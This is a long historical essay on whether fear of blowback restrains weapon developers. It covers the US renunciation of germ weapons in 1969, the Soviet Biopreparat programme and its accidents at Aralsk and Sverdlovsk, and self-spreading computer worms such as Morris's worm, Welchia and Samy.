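The staff judged, in effect, that B in the formula was below zero, because the political harm outweighed the military gain. A developer in that position gives up the weapon even if it sees no chance of a disaster. Fear of blowback may well have made the decision easier, and it may have mattered a lot to DuBridge and the other scientists, but by the government's own assessment the other reasons were enough.

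### Was Nixon's public reason false?

The fear of uncontrollable consequences took up part of one point in the private briefing, but it was the only reason Nixon gave the public for renouncing biological weapons. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and that it might produce global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. He then introduced the renunciation with the word "Therefore". He did not mention that nuclear weapons made germs redundant, or that his generals had little use for them.

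In his review, Tucker calls the stated reasons "demonstrably false". He argues that extensive field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather and terrain. He also considers talk of global plagues irrelevant, because none of the germs in the arsenal spread from person to person and so could not start a secondary epidemic.

The trials could not fully support the first argument. Shady Grove measured how far a cloud travelled and whether it still infected monkeys when it arrived. Those results would help someone plan an attack, but they were little help in predicting how city residents of different ages and states of health would respond, or what would happen in the local wildlife over the following years. Meselson thought an attack intended to kill might kill very few people, while one intended only to incapacitate might kill many, because human resistance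 to infection varies greatly. No trial on caged animals could measure that variation. The footnote in the November report, which relied on the same kind of test results, did not cover strategic attacks.

Tucker's second argument is stronger, but it does not follow that an agent "not contagious from person to person" is "incapable of starting an epidemic". The arsenal included Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, which mosquitoes carry to people, as Meselson told the senators. An attack that infected local animals and insects could in principle have kept causing cases after the cloud dispersed, even if no patient infected another. DuBridge's remark suggests that the president's own scientists did not know whether this would happen.

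Tucker is right that "global epidemics" went far beyond the known properties of these particular weapons. Nixon said "may", and he was speaking of germ warfare in general, which would include agents that other countries might choose. But a listener would have assumed that the United States was giving up weapons that could start a worldwide plague, when the Army had picked its germs to avoid that. Nixon's statement was exaggerated and left out a good deal, but it reflected real uncertainty.

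The Army had already dealt with the most obvious form of blowback through its choice of germs, and the Joint Chiefs were content to keep the resulting weapons. The remaining fear in 1969 was about what the designers might have overlooked, and mainly scientists outside the weapons programme voiced it.

### Nerve gas drifted 30 miles, and the United States kept it

If fear of a weapon escaping its owner had been decisive in 1969, the United States should have been more likely to give up chemical weapons than germs. In March 1968 an aircraft tested a spray system for the nerve agent VX at the Dugway proving ground, and soon afterwards sheep began to die on the surrounding land. Meselson put the number killed at about 6,000, scattered over some 700 square miles at an average distance of about 30 miles from the test area. Tucker's review gives 3,000. By either count, an American chemical weapon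 had caused blowback on American soil in peacetime, while the danger from germs was still hypothetical.

Nixon kept the chemical weapons. He promised that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, but he retained the nerve gas to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The country had about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, including some 13,000 tons of old mustard gas. Wheeler told the November meeting that nobody had ever started using chemicals against a nation that had them too. He added that if only one side had gas, the other would have to prepare for an attack all along the front, while the side with gas could fight without that burden.

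Wheeler and Laird cared about this mission, and hardly anyone at the meeting disputed it. The outcomes track military demand much more closely than they track the record of accidents. Because a nerve agent killed the sheep, their deaths also cannot easily explain why the government gave up biological weapons, although Tucker reports that Ed Regis thought they might. The accident probably did contribute to the decision, but through political pressure rather than fear of the weapon itself, because public anger made Laird ask for a review.

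The comparison is limited because a nerve agent does not multiply. VX can drift and kill, but it thins out and breaks down, while a germ could keep spreading by infecting new hosts. Someone might reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second. Dugway shows that an accident at home was not enough to make the government abandon a weapon it valued, but the possibility of an epidemic may still have influenced its decision on biological weapons.

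The government responded to the danger from chemical weapons by changing their design. Engineers were working on binary weapons, shells or bombs that hold two relatively harmless chemicals in separate compartments. The chemicals mix to form the nerve agent only after firing. If the army stored and transported the two components separately, an accident could not release any gas. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group did not expect binaries before 1974. At the November meeting, DuBridge recommended them to reduce the danger of moving the weapons, and Laird said they were close. As with the British after Loos, fear of an accident led to a safer weapon. Binaries also gave the army a reason to keep chemical weapons, since they would remove many of the objections to storing them.

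### The toxin decision of February 1970

Nixon's announcement had left out toxins, and officials soon argued about whether they counted as chemical or biological. Toxins are produced by living things but cannot reproduce or start an epidemic. If the government had given up germs because they might spread, it could have called toxins chemicals and kept them.

The toxin stockpile was fairly small. Wampler lists 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin from staphylococcus bacteria, and tiny quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom for research. The Joint Chiefs considered only the incapacitating toxin worth further research. Nixon renounced all of these toxins in February 1970.

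Fear of contagion cannot explain why the United States also gave up toxins, which do not spread from person to person. Toxins act like nerve gas, but the public associated them with germs, and the government treated them as germs. Keeping them would also have been awkward. Making a bacterial toxin in quantity requires growing the bacteria, so the United States would have needed a working germ factory a few months after telling the world it had given up germ warfare.

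This also weakens the toxin case as evidence about the November decision. By February Nixon had a reputation as a peacemaker, and a few hundred pounds of toxin were not worth damaging it. Keeping them would have hurt him more than it would have a year earlier, because he had already renounced germ weapons. His decision on toxins shows that consistency and public opinion were enough to end a small programme that few people wanted, but not that they would have been enough to end the germ programme, although it too was small and had few defenders.

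### What remained after the renunciation

The Army destroyed its germ weapons over the next three years, and the American decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. But in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler reports that the stock included 100 grams of anthrax, as well as smallpox, which is highly contagious. Evidently the rule about diseases that do not spread had never covered everything the government held.

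Defensive research also kept dangerous germs in American laboratories. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army scientist at Fort Detrick, although a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the country suffered blowback from its defensive work more than thirty years after it stopped making biological weapons.

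Nixon's order bound only the United States. The officials who drafted the November report had thought the Soviet Union would be reluctant to start a germ war because of its own vulnerabilities, but they admitted they knew very little about what the Soviets were building.

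## The Soviet biological weapons programme and Biopreparat

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group forecast in November 1969 that Soviet vulnerabilities would "weigh heavily against" starting a germ war. About two years later, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme, which became by far the largest in the world. Its weapons included smallpox and plague, which are contagious and could have spread back to the Soviet Union.

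Moscow's expansion of its capacity to make germ weapons did not prove the Americans wrong, because their forecast was about the use of such weapons. It did show that whatever vulnerability the Soviets felt was not enough to stop them from building. The forecast seems to go back to an intelligence estimate of February 1969, which Mauroni reprints. The analysts thought political considerations would weigh most heavily against a Soviet germ attack and mentioned the population's vulnerability only as a further restraint, but by November the Americans were treating that vulnerability as the main restraint.

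The February analysts had also seen recent evidence that the Soviets were developing germ weapons. Some of it indicated that commanders could receive the weapons if the enemy was forcing Warsaw Pact armies to retreat. A retreating army would leave the contaminated ground to the enemy, whereas Japanese troops in Zhejiang entered ground that their own side had contaminated.

### From the typhus years to the 1960s

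Soviet leaders knew what an epidemic could do at home. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes an estimate of 20 to 30 million typhus cases between 1918 and 1922, with about one patient in ten dying. Lenin said that either the lice would defeat socialism or socialism would defeat the lice. In 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council secretly ordered work on germ weapons and defences against them. The first weapons used natural germs that had caused devastating epidemics during the First World War and the civil war. The memory of those epidemics evidently did not deter the military, and may have given it the idea for the weapons.

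Two foreign sources encouraged the programme after 1945. The Red Army captured staff of Japan's Unit 731, and what they said under interrogation probably impressed Soviet leaders with the power of germ weapons. It is not clear whether the prisoners mentioned the Japanese soldiers who had fallen ill in Zhejiang. Soviet officials also read an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, the American bacteriologist who had reported the boomerang argument. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Rosebury's writings were the main reason the government strengthened the programme in the 1950s.

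The Soviets had made weapons from smallpox and plague before the expansion, so they had never followed the American rule against agents that spread between people. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, which was also the first argument in Kissinger's briefing to Nixon. According to Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in Biopreparat, the military command considered closing the programme. If it had done so, the two countries might have given up biological weapons at about the same time and for similar reasons.

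### The expansion and the broken treaty

The Soviet leadership decided to rebuild the programme around genetic engineering, which was just emerging in Western laboratories. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971. A top-secret edict that year also ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian drug and microbiology industry but reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff.

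Biopreparat worked alongside the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. By Leitenberg's count, the system had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, as well as a large testing ground on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were held in reserve. If the leadership expected a major war with the United States, it could order them to start up, and within a year they could begin producing thousands of tons of agent.

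Smallpox and plague stayed on the list of weapons. Zilinskas also lists four contagious livestock diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, a cattle plague. The Soviet Union had many cattle of its own, so these weapons put Soviet farms at risk, much as wheat rust put American farms at risk.

The programme had weaknesses. Leitenberg reports that its stockpiles in 1990 still held older strains that had not been genetically modified. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the Soviets never perfected delivery vehicles such as missile warheads, and suggests that the leaders were conflicted over how and when to use the weapons. They may have been, but engineering problems would have left the same gaps.

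Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after approving the expansion. The treaty came into force in March 1975, which made the programme illegal, but the Soviet Union continued it for more than fifteen years and lied to other governments about it. There was little risk that the treaty would expose the programme, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site inspection provisions from the British draft.

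### Why Moscow expanded

Zilinskas attributes much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who, according to several scientists, had no personal interest in germ weapons. Ovchinnikov wanted to rescue Soviet biology. Until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who promoted his methods with doctored data, and the state had banned the teaching of ordinary genetics. Western scientists were now learning to alter genes directly, and Ovchinnikov probably feared that Soviet biology would fall too far behind to catch up.

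Military funding was the quickest remedy. Colleagues credit Ovchinnikov with saying that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to persuade the leadership. In the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

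Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik had not read it, but friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him that Ovchinnikov called the new biology vital to national defence and said it would need large state resources for a long time.

Soviet scientists had used this argument before. *Military Thought (USSR): Modern War and Certain Biological Problems* (Frank, 1978), a CIA translation of a secret 1962 Soviet article, described how Western countries could use biology for military purposes. Frank, a biophysicist, concluded that developing the biological sciences was a national task because it would strengthen the country's defences.

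The scientists benefited from the programme partly through laboratories, equipment and careers, which didn't depend on anyone ever using the weapons. This helps explain how a programme can grow without a convincing military purpose. B in the formula was large for the people proposing the work, while the loss if a weapon spread out of control would have fallen mostly on others, long afterwards.

Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the General Staff, and found one in Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and general who had run the germ programme since the 1950s. Smirnov had to defend the programme against colleagues who considered it useless. Genetic engineering gave him a new argument, since the Americans might be using it to make weapons.

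Many people in the Soviet programme believed, or at least constantly heard, that the Americans were cheating. The former scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed all had to attend briefings where officers of the KGB, the state security service, told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited an American germ warfare site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial.

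The heads of the Soviet intelligence services probably knew that the United States had disposed of its biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks they would have seen raw reports showing this, but would not necessarily have passed the information on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for the projects they favoured. The scientists may therefore have sincerely feared American cheating, while some of their superiors may only have found that fear useful.

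The United States had given the Soviets some reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement of November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned about this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The false messages thus reached Moscow while Soviet leaders were making their decision.

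Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not influence the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention it, Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, and the officials and scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had mattered. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision, and few of the people he interviewed could have known what the General Staff had read in 1970. The messages may have helped Smirnov's side a little, but Ovchinnikov's campaign and the habit of matching American weapons could have led to the expansion without them.

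Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was unlikely to stop the programme. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev was plainly afraid of a catastrophe, but his fear made him avoid thinking about such questions and leave military decisions to the defence minister, who was less afraid.

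Secrecy further reduced the number of people who could object. The germ programme was more highly classified than the nuclear one, and very few officials knew that the leadership was considering an expansion. In Washington, the clearest warning about epidemics had come from Lee DuBridge, a science adviser outside the weapons programme. Perhaps somebody gave Brezhnev a similar warning, but the Soviet scientists closest to him were asking for the money. Secrecy also meant that the Soviet weapons could not deter an attack, the purpose American generals had claimed for their own, because the enemy did not know about them.

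### Did the planners consider an epidemic at home?

Historians have found no document in which the people who approved the expansion discuss whether one of their weapons could start an epidemic in the Soviet Union. This does not show that they ignored the danger, because their papers are still classified. According to Zilinskas, the officers who ran the military side have spoken about the programme only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at that level.

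The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from secret Soviet military journals that the CIA obtained. *Military Thought (USSR): The Employment of Biological Weapons* (1976) is the CIA's translation of a 1964 article by Colonel A. Vorobyev, an army doctor. Vorobyev wrote that when armies first studied germ weapons, they worried that an epidemic might spread to their own troops. He thought the main danger now was that an attacker would misjudge how far the cloud would travel. He expected armies to prefer non-contagious diseases near the front, but thought an attacker striking deep inside a country would consider the ability to cause an epidemic "a positive factor".

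The article's subtitle is "According to American Information", so Vorobyev may only have been reporting what he took to be American thinking. But he noted that many of the agents the Americans were studying do not pass between people, so his remark about epidemics fits the Soviet arsenal better than the American one. Soviet officers sometimes discussed their own ideas by attributing them to foreigners, and he may have been doing so here. If he was, Soviet specialists had considered blowback by 1964 and decided that distance would prevent it.

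Zilinskas reconstructs what the planners might have intended, drawing partly on the opinions of former weapons scientists. In a full nuclear war with the United States, the Soviet Union might have used smallpox or plague against the survivors, because an ocean would separate the epidemic from its own people. Against China, with which it shared a 4,300-kilometre land border, he thinks the planners would have avoided contagious agents and used something like the Marburg virus. Zilinskas treats Marburg as non-contagious, although it can pass between people through close contact. His reconstruction is sensible, but it is conjecture about what a careful planner would have done and doesn't establish what Soviet planners did.

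The idea that an ocean would protect the Soviet Union also depends on whether its weapons could reach America, and the evidence on this conflicts. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviets had prepared intercontinental missiles to carry germs, including smallpox and plague. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for such missiles. He says the Soviets could deliver germs only from medium bombers, which could reach no part of the mainland United States except Alaska, so the targets would have been Europe and China. If Leitenberg is right, the Soviet Union had prepared contagious weapons for use mainly on its own landmass, and distance would have protected it much less than Vorobyev supposed.

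Vaccination offered some protection against smallpox. Zilinskas says that almost the whole Soviet population had been vaccinated at the time of the decision, while coverage was lower in several countries near China. But the Soviet Union stopped routine vaccination after smallpox was eradicated at the end of the 1970s, so children born later had no immunity. The military still kept smallpox as a weapon. It could have vaccinated people again before an attack, but that would have taken time and might have revealed the plan.

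Soviet army doctors knew how hard mass vaccination would be. Vorobyev and Maslov (1976), in *Military Thought (USSR): Biological Weapons and Some Problems of Antibiological Defense*, doubted that the country could vaccinate perhaps tens of millions of people against every germ an enemy might use, and added that the side effects could put whole units out of action. An attacker can vaccinate its own side more easily because it knows which disease is coming and when. But plague was harder to protect against than smallpox, and one aim of the new programme was to produce strains that could overcome vaccines and antibiotics. Progress towards that aim made existing medicines less reliable for protecting the Soviet side.

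Keeping contagious agents for all-out war would have been a third protection. Alibek says that Soviet doctrine assigned smallpox, plague and anthrax to distant strategic targets, and the reserve factories suggest that the leadership expected to need large quantities only on the eve of a major war. A government in such a war might already have lost most of its cities, so the additional loss from an epidemic, L in the formula, would look much smaller than in peacetime. But keeping the agents for all-out war restricts only deliberate use, and an accident can happen at any time.

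### Four accidents on Soviet territory

Soviet authorities had direct experience of blowback from accidents, which began long before the programme expanded. Zilinskas dates the earliest to 1937. Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's germ warfare institute outside Moscow, infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. Before he felt ill, he travelled into Moscow to report on his progress and infected two people there. All three died. Health officials acted quickly and prevented a wider outbreak.

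The Kremlin concluded that the institute had endangered the capital and moved it to Gorodomlya Island, in a lake about 350 kilometres north-west of Moscow. The move was a response to the fear of blowback, and it protected the people who made the decision. The work continued on the island, where the army also set up an open-air testing ground. However, several Russian accounts date Berlin's death to December 1939, and if they are right, it cannot have caused the move.

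The second accident was a smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. Zilinskas writes that wind carried the virus from an open-air weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island to a research ship, where it infected a scientist. He says the scientist infected 11 people after returning to port, five of whom died. He dates the outbreak to 1972, but the Soviet health officials who investigated at the time recorded it in the autumn of 1971, with ten cases and three deaths. The authorities closed off the town and vaccinated tens of thousands of people.

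Those investigators did not mention a weapons test. They supposed the scientist had caught smallpox ashore at another port, although she later said she had not left the ship there. In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a general who had helped run the Soviet defence against germ weapons, told the newspaper *Moscow News* that a test on the island had caused the outbreak. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres of the island, when it should have stayed 40 kilometres away. Burgasov was recalling events from thirty years before and got some details wrong, such as how many patients survived. Still, he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own service, and smallpox had otherwise disappeared from the Soviet Union. A test is the more likely cause, but the proof would be in military records that no outsider has seen.

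Burgasov added that he had asked the General Staff to stop trains from calling at Aralsk, for fear of spreading the disease across the country, and had telephoned Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. If his memory was accurate, senior officials knew in the autumn of 1971 that one of their own weapons had started an epidemic on Soviet soil. By Leitenberg's dating, the Central Committee approved the expansion within a few months. That would make Aralsk the strongest evidence in this case against the claim that fear of blowback restrains developers. But perhaps nobody told the committee's members, and the quick vaccination campaign that ended the outbreak may have reassured those who did know.

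The Soviets kept the testing ground open after Aralsk and used it to test the new programme's weapons. They had chosen the site because it was so remote.

The deadliest of the accidents happened in April 1979 at Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The army had a germ warfare plant in a closed compound there. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said the plant had a long history of work on anthrax. Spores escaped and drifted over part of the city and then six villages. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later traced at least 66 deaths and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Alibek, who was not in Sverdlovsk at the time, blamed workers who had failed to replace a filter.

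Moscow insisted for more than a decade that people had eaten contaminated meat, until Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. *The Biological Warfare Threat* cites a magazine report that only a chance change in the wind had kept the cloud away from the main part of the city. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the outbreak was limited to those who had breathed the spores. Smallpox released in a similar accident could have kept spreading long after the cloud had gone.

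As in 1937, the government responded to harm in a big city by moving the work elsewhere. It closed the production plant at Sverdlovsk and transferred its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Alibek took over the Stepnogorsk plant in 1983 and developed a more powerful anthrax weapon there.

The programme's secrecy also protected the officials responsible. The victims' families did not know whom to blame, so the political damage at home was small while the cover story lasted. In *Military Secret*, published in the Moscow paper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* in August 1990, the journalist Zenova (1990) demanded an investigation. She began with the American sheep that had died near Dugway in 1968 and the military officials who had denied any involvement. In the American case, public anger had reached the defence secretary within about a year.

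The last of the four accidents killed one man, Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in western Siberia. In April 1988 he pricked himself with a needle while working with the Marburg virus, and he died about two weeks later. According to Alibek, Ustinov's colleagues recovered the virus from his body, found it more dangerous than the strain they had been using, and adopted it for their weapon. Zilinskas confirms that the programme made a weapon from Marburg virus, but the claim about where the final strain came from depends on Alibek's account.

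### The weapons were built, but were they used?

Alibek also claimed that the Soviet Union had used germs in war. As a medical student in the 1970s, he studied a 1942 outbreak of tularemia, a disease of rodents and other animals that also infects people, among the armies near Stalingrad. He noticed that it seemed to have struck German troops first, then many Soviet soldiers and civilians. He suspected that the Red Army had released the germ and that the wind or infected rodents had carried it back to the Soviet side. An old officer from the wartime programme later convinced him that he was right.

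Alibek based his account on his own reading of the medical records and on one man's recollection. If he was right, the outbreak was a clear example of blowback, which the Soviets experienced and then disregarded. But in *Military Medicine* in 2001, Eric Croddy and Sarka Krcalova argued that the outbreak was probably natural. Tularemia was already common in the region, and the fighting had left grain standing in the fields, which allowed rodents to multiply. Most specialists now find their explanation more convincing, and nobody has established that the Soviet Union ever used germ weapons on a large scale.

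Alibek's account is most reliable on what he saw and managed himself, such as the Biopreparat institutes and the plant at Stepnogorsk. Other defectors and former employees describe the same organisation. He was mostly repeating what others had told him about Stalingrad, the missiles and the General Staff's plans. He also seems to have believed for a long time the official story that the Americans still had a biological weapons programme. By his own account, he stopped believing it only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that no programme was left.

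The American forecast of 1969 therefore has not been refuted in the form the officials gave it. The Soviet Union did not start a germ war, but it also never fought the kind of war for which it had built the weapons, and it had to consider the threat of nuclear retaliation if it attacked the United States or its allies. Fear of a returning epidemic may have contributed to this third kind of restraint, building a weapon but not using it, but the threat of retaliation alone would have been enough.

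The few leadership papers that researchers have obtained come from the end of the programme. They show that by November 1986 officials were discussing what they called "Special Problems" and proposing to destroy the stockpiles of germ weapons but keep everything else. According to Leitenberg, the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, around the time that Pasechnik defected and told the British what he knew. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev at least a dozen times to close the programme, and he denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it did and promised to end it, but the officers who had run it kept their posts. In 2016, when Zilinskas was writing, the Ministry of Defence still had three biological institutes that no foreign inspector had been allowed to enter.

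## The Morris worm and other worms released by individuals

The gas and germ weapons of the earlier cases needed factories, budgets and a government's approval. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help, needs only one capable programmer. That programmer can release it without a superior's order and before any adviser can object. Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released the best-known early example on 2 November 1988. He meant it to spread quietly, but within hours it was overloading computers across the United States.

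### How a small error becomes a large outbreak

A worm multiplies because each new copy makes further copies. An author who expects the number of copies to double every two hours will expect one copy to become 64 in twelve hours. If the number doubles every hour instead, there will be 4,096. The author has then misjudged the speed by a factor of two and the size of the outbreak by a factor of 64, and the gap keeps widening until the worm runs short of vulnerable computers or people shut it out. Watching the start doesn't help much, because after two hours the author would see four copies instead of two.

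Some programmers already knew how easily they could lose control of a worm. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), the Purdue University computer scientist Eugene Spafford traces the first programs called worms to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where researchers built them in the late 1970s to do useful work on cooperating machines. Two of those researchers, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, reported in 1982 that they had left a small worm running overnight and found crashed computers all over the building the next morning. They were able to stop it because they had expected that something might go wrong and had built in an emergency command.

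### What Morris intended

According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. He designed the worm to use little computing time, so that it would not disrupt anyone's work, and made it hard to detect and remove. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its connection with Cornell.

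Morris has never publicly explained his motives. On his lawyer's advice, he declined to speak to Cornell's commission, so its members could only guess. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, quotes their suggestion that the worm may have been "the unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker". The code is better evidence. Morris apparently didn't want to do harm, since Spafford, who studied the code, found no commands meant to damage computers, although Morris could easily have added some. But Spafford also found nothing that would halt the spread, so Morris had no equivalent of the Xerox emergency command.

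### The check and the one-in-seven rule

Morris did foresee one danger, which was that several copies on the same computer would slow it down, reveal the worm and eventually crash the machine. He therefore had the worm check whether a computer already held a copy, and move on if it did. But defenders could easily keep the worm out by programming their computers to report a copy that wasn't there. To get round this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He also counted on people shutting their computers down every week or two, which would clear out any copies that had built up.

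If each computer had faced one attempt a day, the rule would have added about one extra copy a week, and the shutdowns would have roughly kept pace. But attempts were far more frequent. According to Spafford's chronology, one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7.30 a.m. If the rule had applied to all of them, it would have added about 32 extra copies that night. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine, normally below 10, rose to 100 within an hour.

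The extra copies made the problem worse. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two of the MIT programmers who analyzed the worm, point out in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that a computer with several copies attacked others faster, perhaps in proportion to the number it held. They also found that the worm's check for other copies was unreliable. Copies that arrived at nearly the same moment could miss each other, and so could copies on a slow or busy machine. An overloaded computer was therefore more likely to accept more copies.

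Eichin and Rochlis put most of the blame on these flaws in the check. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause, but he describes the rule differently from the court. In his reading of the code, one copy in seven never checked for others. Both errors led to the same overload, and either one alone might have caused an outbreak.

The rule shows that Morris was more afraid of defenders killing the worm easily than of it multiplying too much, because he accepted more of the second risk to reduce the first. The internet security expert Steven Bellovin said in Computerwoche's *Where Is Robert Morris Now* that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

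The Harvard Crimson's *Virus Inquiry Hears Vital Harvard Testimony* (1988) reported that MIT programmers blamed a programming error, which made the worm reproduce in every 10th computer instead of every 10,000th. If so, Morris's plan was sound and he made a mistake in carrying it out. But according to the court's account, which draws on the trial, Morris chose the number seven on purpose and misjudged its effect. The Cornell commission judged him more harshly, saying he had ignored "the clear potential consequences".

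### How many computers the worm hit

The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers began as a guess about MIT. On the evening after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 per cent "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied that percentage to the whole internet, and some then wrote that the worm had infected at least 6,000 machines.

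MIT was a poor sample because the worm could infect only two makes of computer running certain versions of Unix, and some sites had many more of these than others. Staff at the research institute SRI found it on a third to a half of the more than 120 machines in one centre. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that nobody had made an official count. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and put the number of infected machines between 1,000 and 3,000. This lower range has somewhat better support, since it at least came from asking people at different sites. The same researcher estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million.

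### A warning that arrived too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected and contacted friends at Harvard. One of them, Andy Sudduth, posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 a.m. on 3 November with three steps for stopping the worm. By the Cornell commission's timing, this was about eight hours after the release.

Hardly anyone saw Sudduth's message in time. Overloaded computers and disconnected networks delayed email, and many sites had shut down their mail services because the worm was using them to spread. Eichin and Rochlis write of a 20-hour delay at one relay, but the time stamps they reproduce show that the message reached MIT on Saturday morning, about two days after Sudduth sent it. A programmer at Berkeley had posted a first fix less than three hours after Sudduth's message, and most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening.

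This was a mild form of blowback. The worm infected computers at Morris's own university and blocked the network he needed to call it off. But he had also waited for hours and then relied on one anonymous message. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* reports the commission's finding that he made only minimal efforts to stop the spread. A telephone call under his own name to the programmers at Berkeley or MIT would probably have done more.

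### Welchia and Samy

An unknown author released Welchia in August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster had begun infecting Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the machine. On a single computer this often did what the author wanted. But each copy also sent out signals to find other computers, and the traffic from thousands of copies clogged networks. Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in system.

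Unlike Morris, Welchia's author programmed the worm to delete itself in 2004. This limited how long Welchia would last but not how much traffic it produced, and the traffic caused harm within days. Getting the growth rate right would not have been enough to prevent this, because the author also had to consider what all the copies would do together.

Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old in Los Angeles, put no limit on his worm's spread. In October 2005 he added a hidden program to his profile on MySpace, then one of the largest social networks. Users who viewed the profile automatically sent him a friend request, and the program copied itself to their profiles with a line calling him their hero. In an account he posted online, Kamkar wrote that about 200 people had caught it after some eight hours, which he calculated as 600 new friends a day. An hour later the total had more than doubled, and he realised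 that the growth was exponential. Within a day of its release the worm had spread to more than a million users, and MySpace took the whole site offline to remove it.

When Kamkar estimated 600 a day, he assumed the worm would keep spreading at a steady pace. Many people would have made the same mistake, because most things people release do not multiply. He was surprised even though Morris's worm was by then 17 years old and famous among programmers.

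Fear of blowback can restrain only developers who foresee the harm, and these three foresaw too little of it. Haig's officers at Loos told headquarters that the wind was wrong, and the commanders knowingly took the risk, but nobody is known to have warned Morris. The only outside opinion of the worm on record may be an encouraging message from his friend Paul Graham, who asked a week before the release for "any news on the brilliant project". The Cornell commission found the message but could not establish what the project was.

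It is less clear that foreseeing blowback alone would have stopped them. Most of the damage fell on strangers and little on the developers themselves, so L in the formula was low even for someone who had estimated the spread correctly. However, Morris tried to stop his worm and Welchia's author was trying to help, so they seem to have cared about other people's losses too. With a correct forecast, they might well have held back, as much out of concern for others as out of fear for themselves.

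### Did punishment deter later authors?

Courts can punish a worm's author for harm to others. Such punishment is not blowback, but it could also deter authors by raising their expected loss. Morris had little reason to expect it in 1988. In June 1989, the GAO found that no federal prosecutor had yet brought a case over a virus or worm, and that it was unclear whether existing law covered all viruses and worms.

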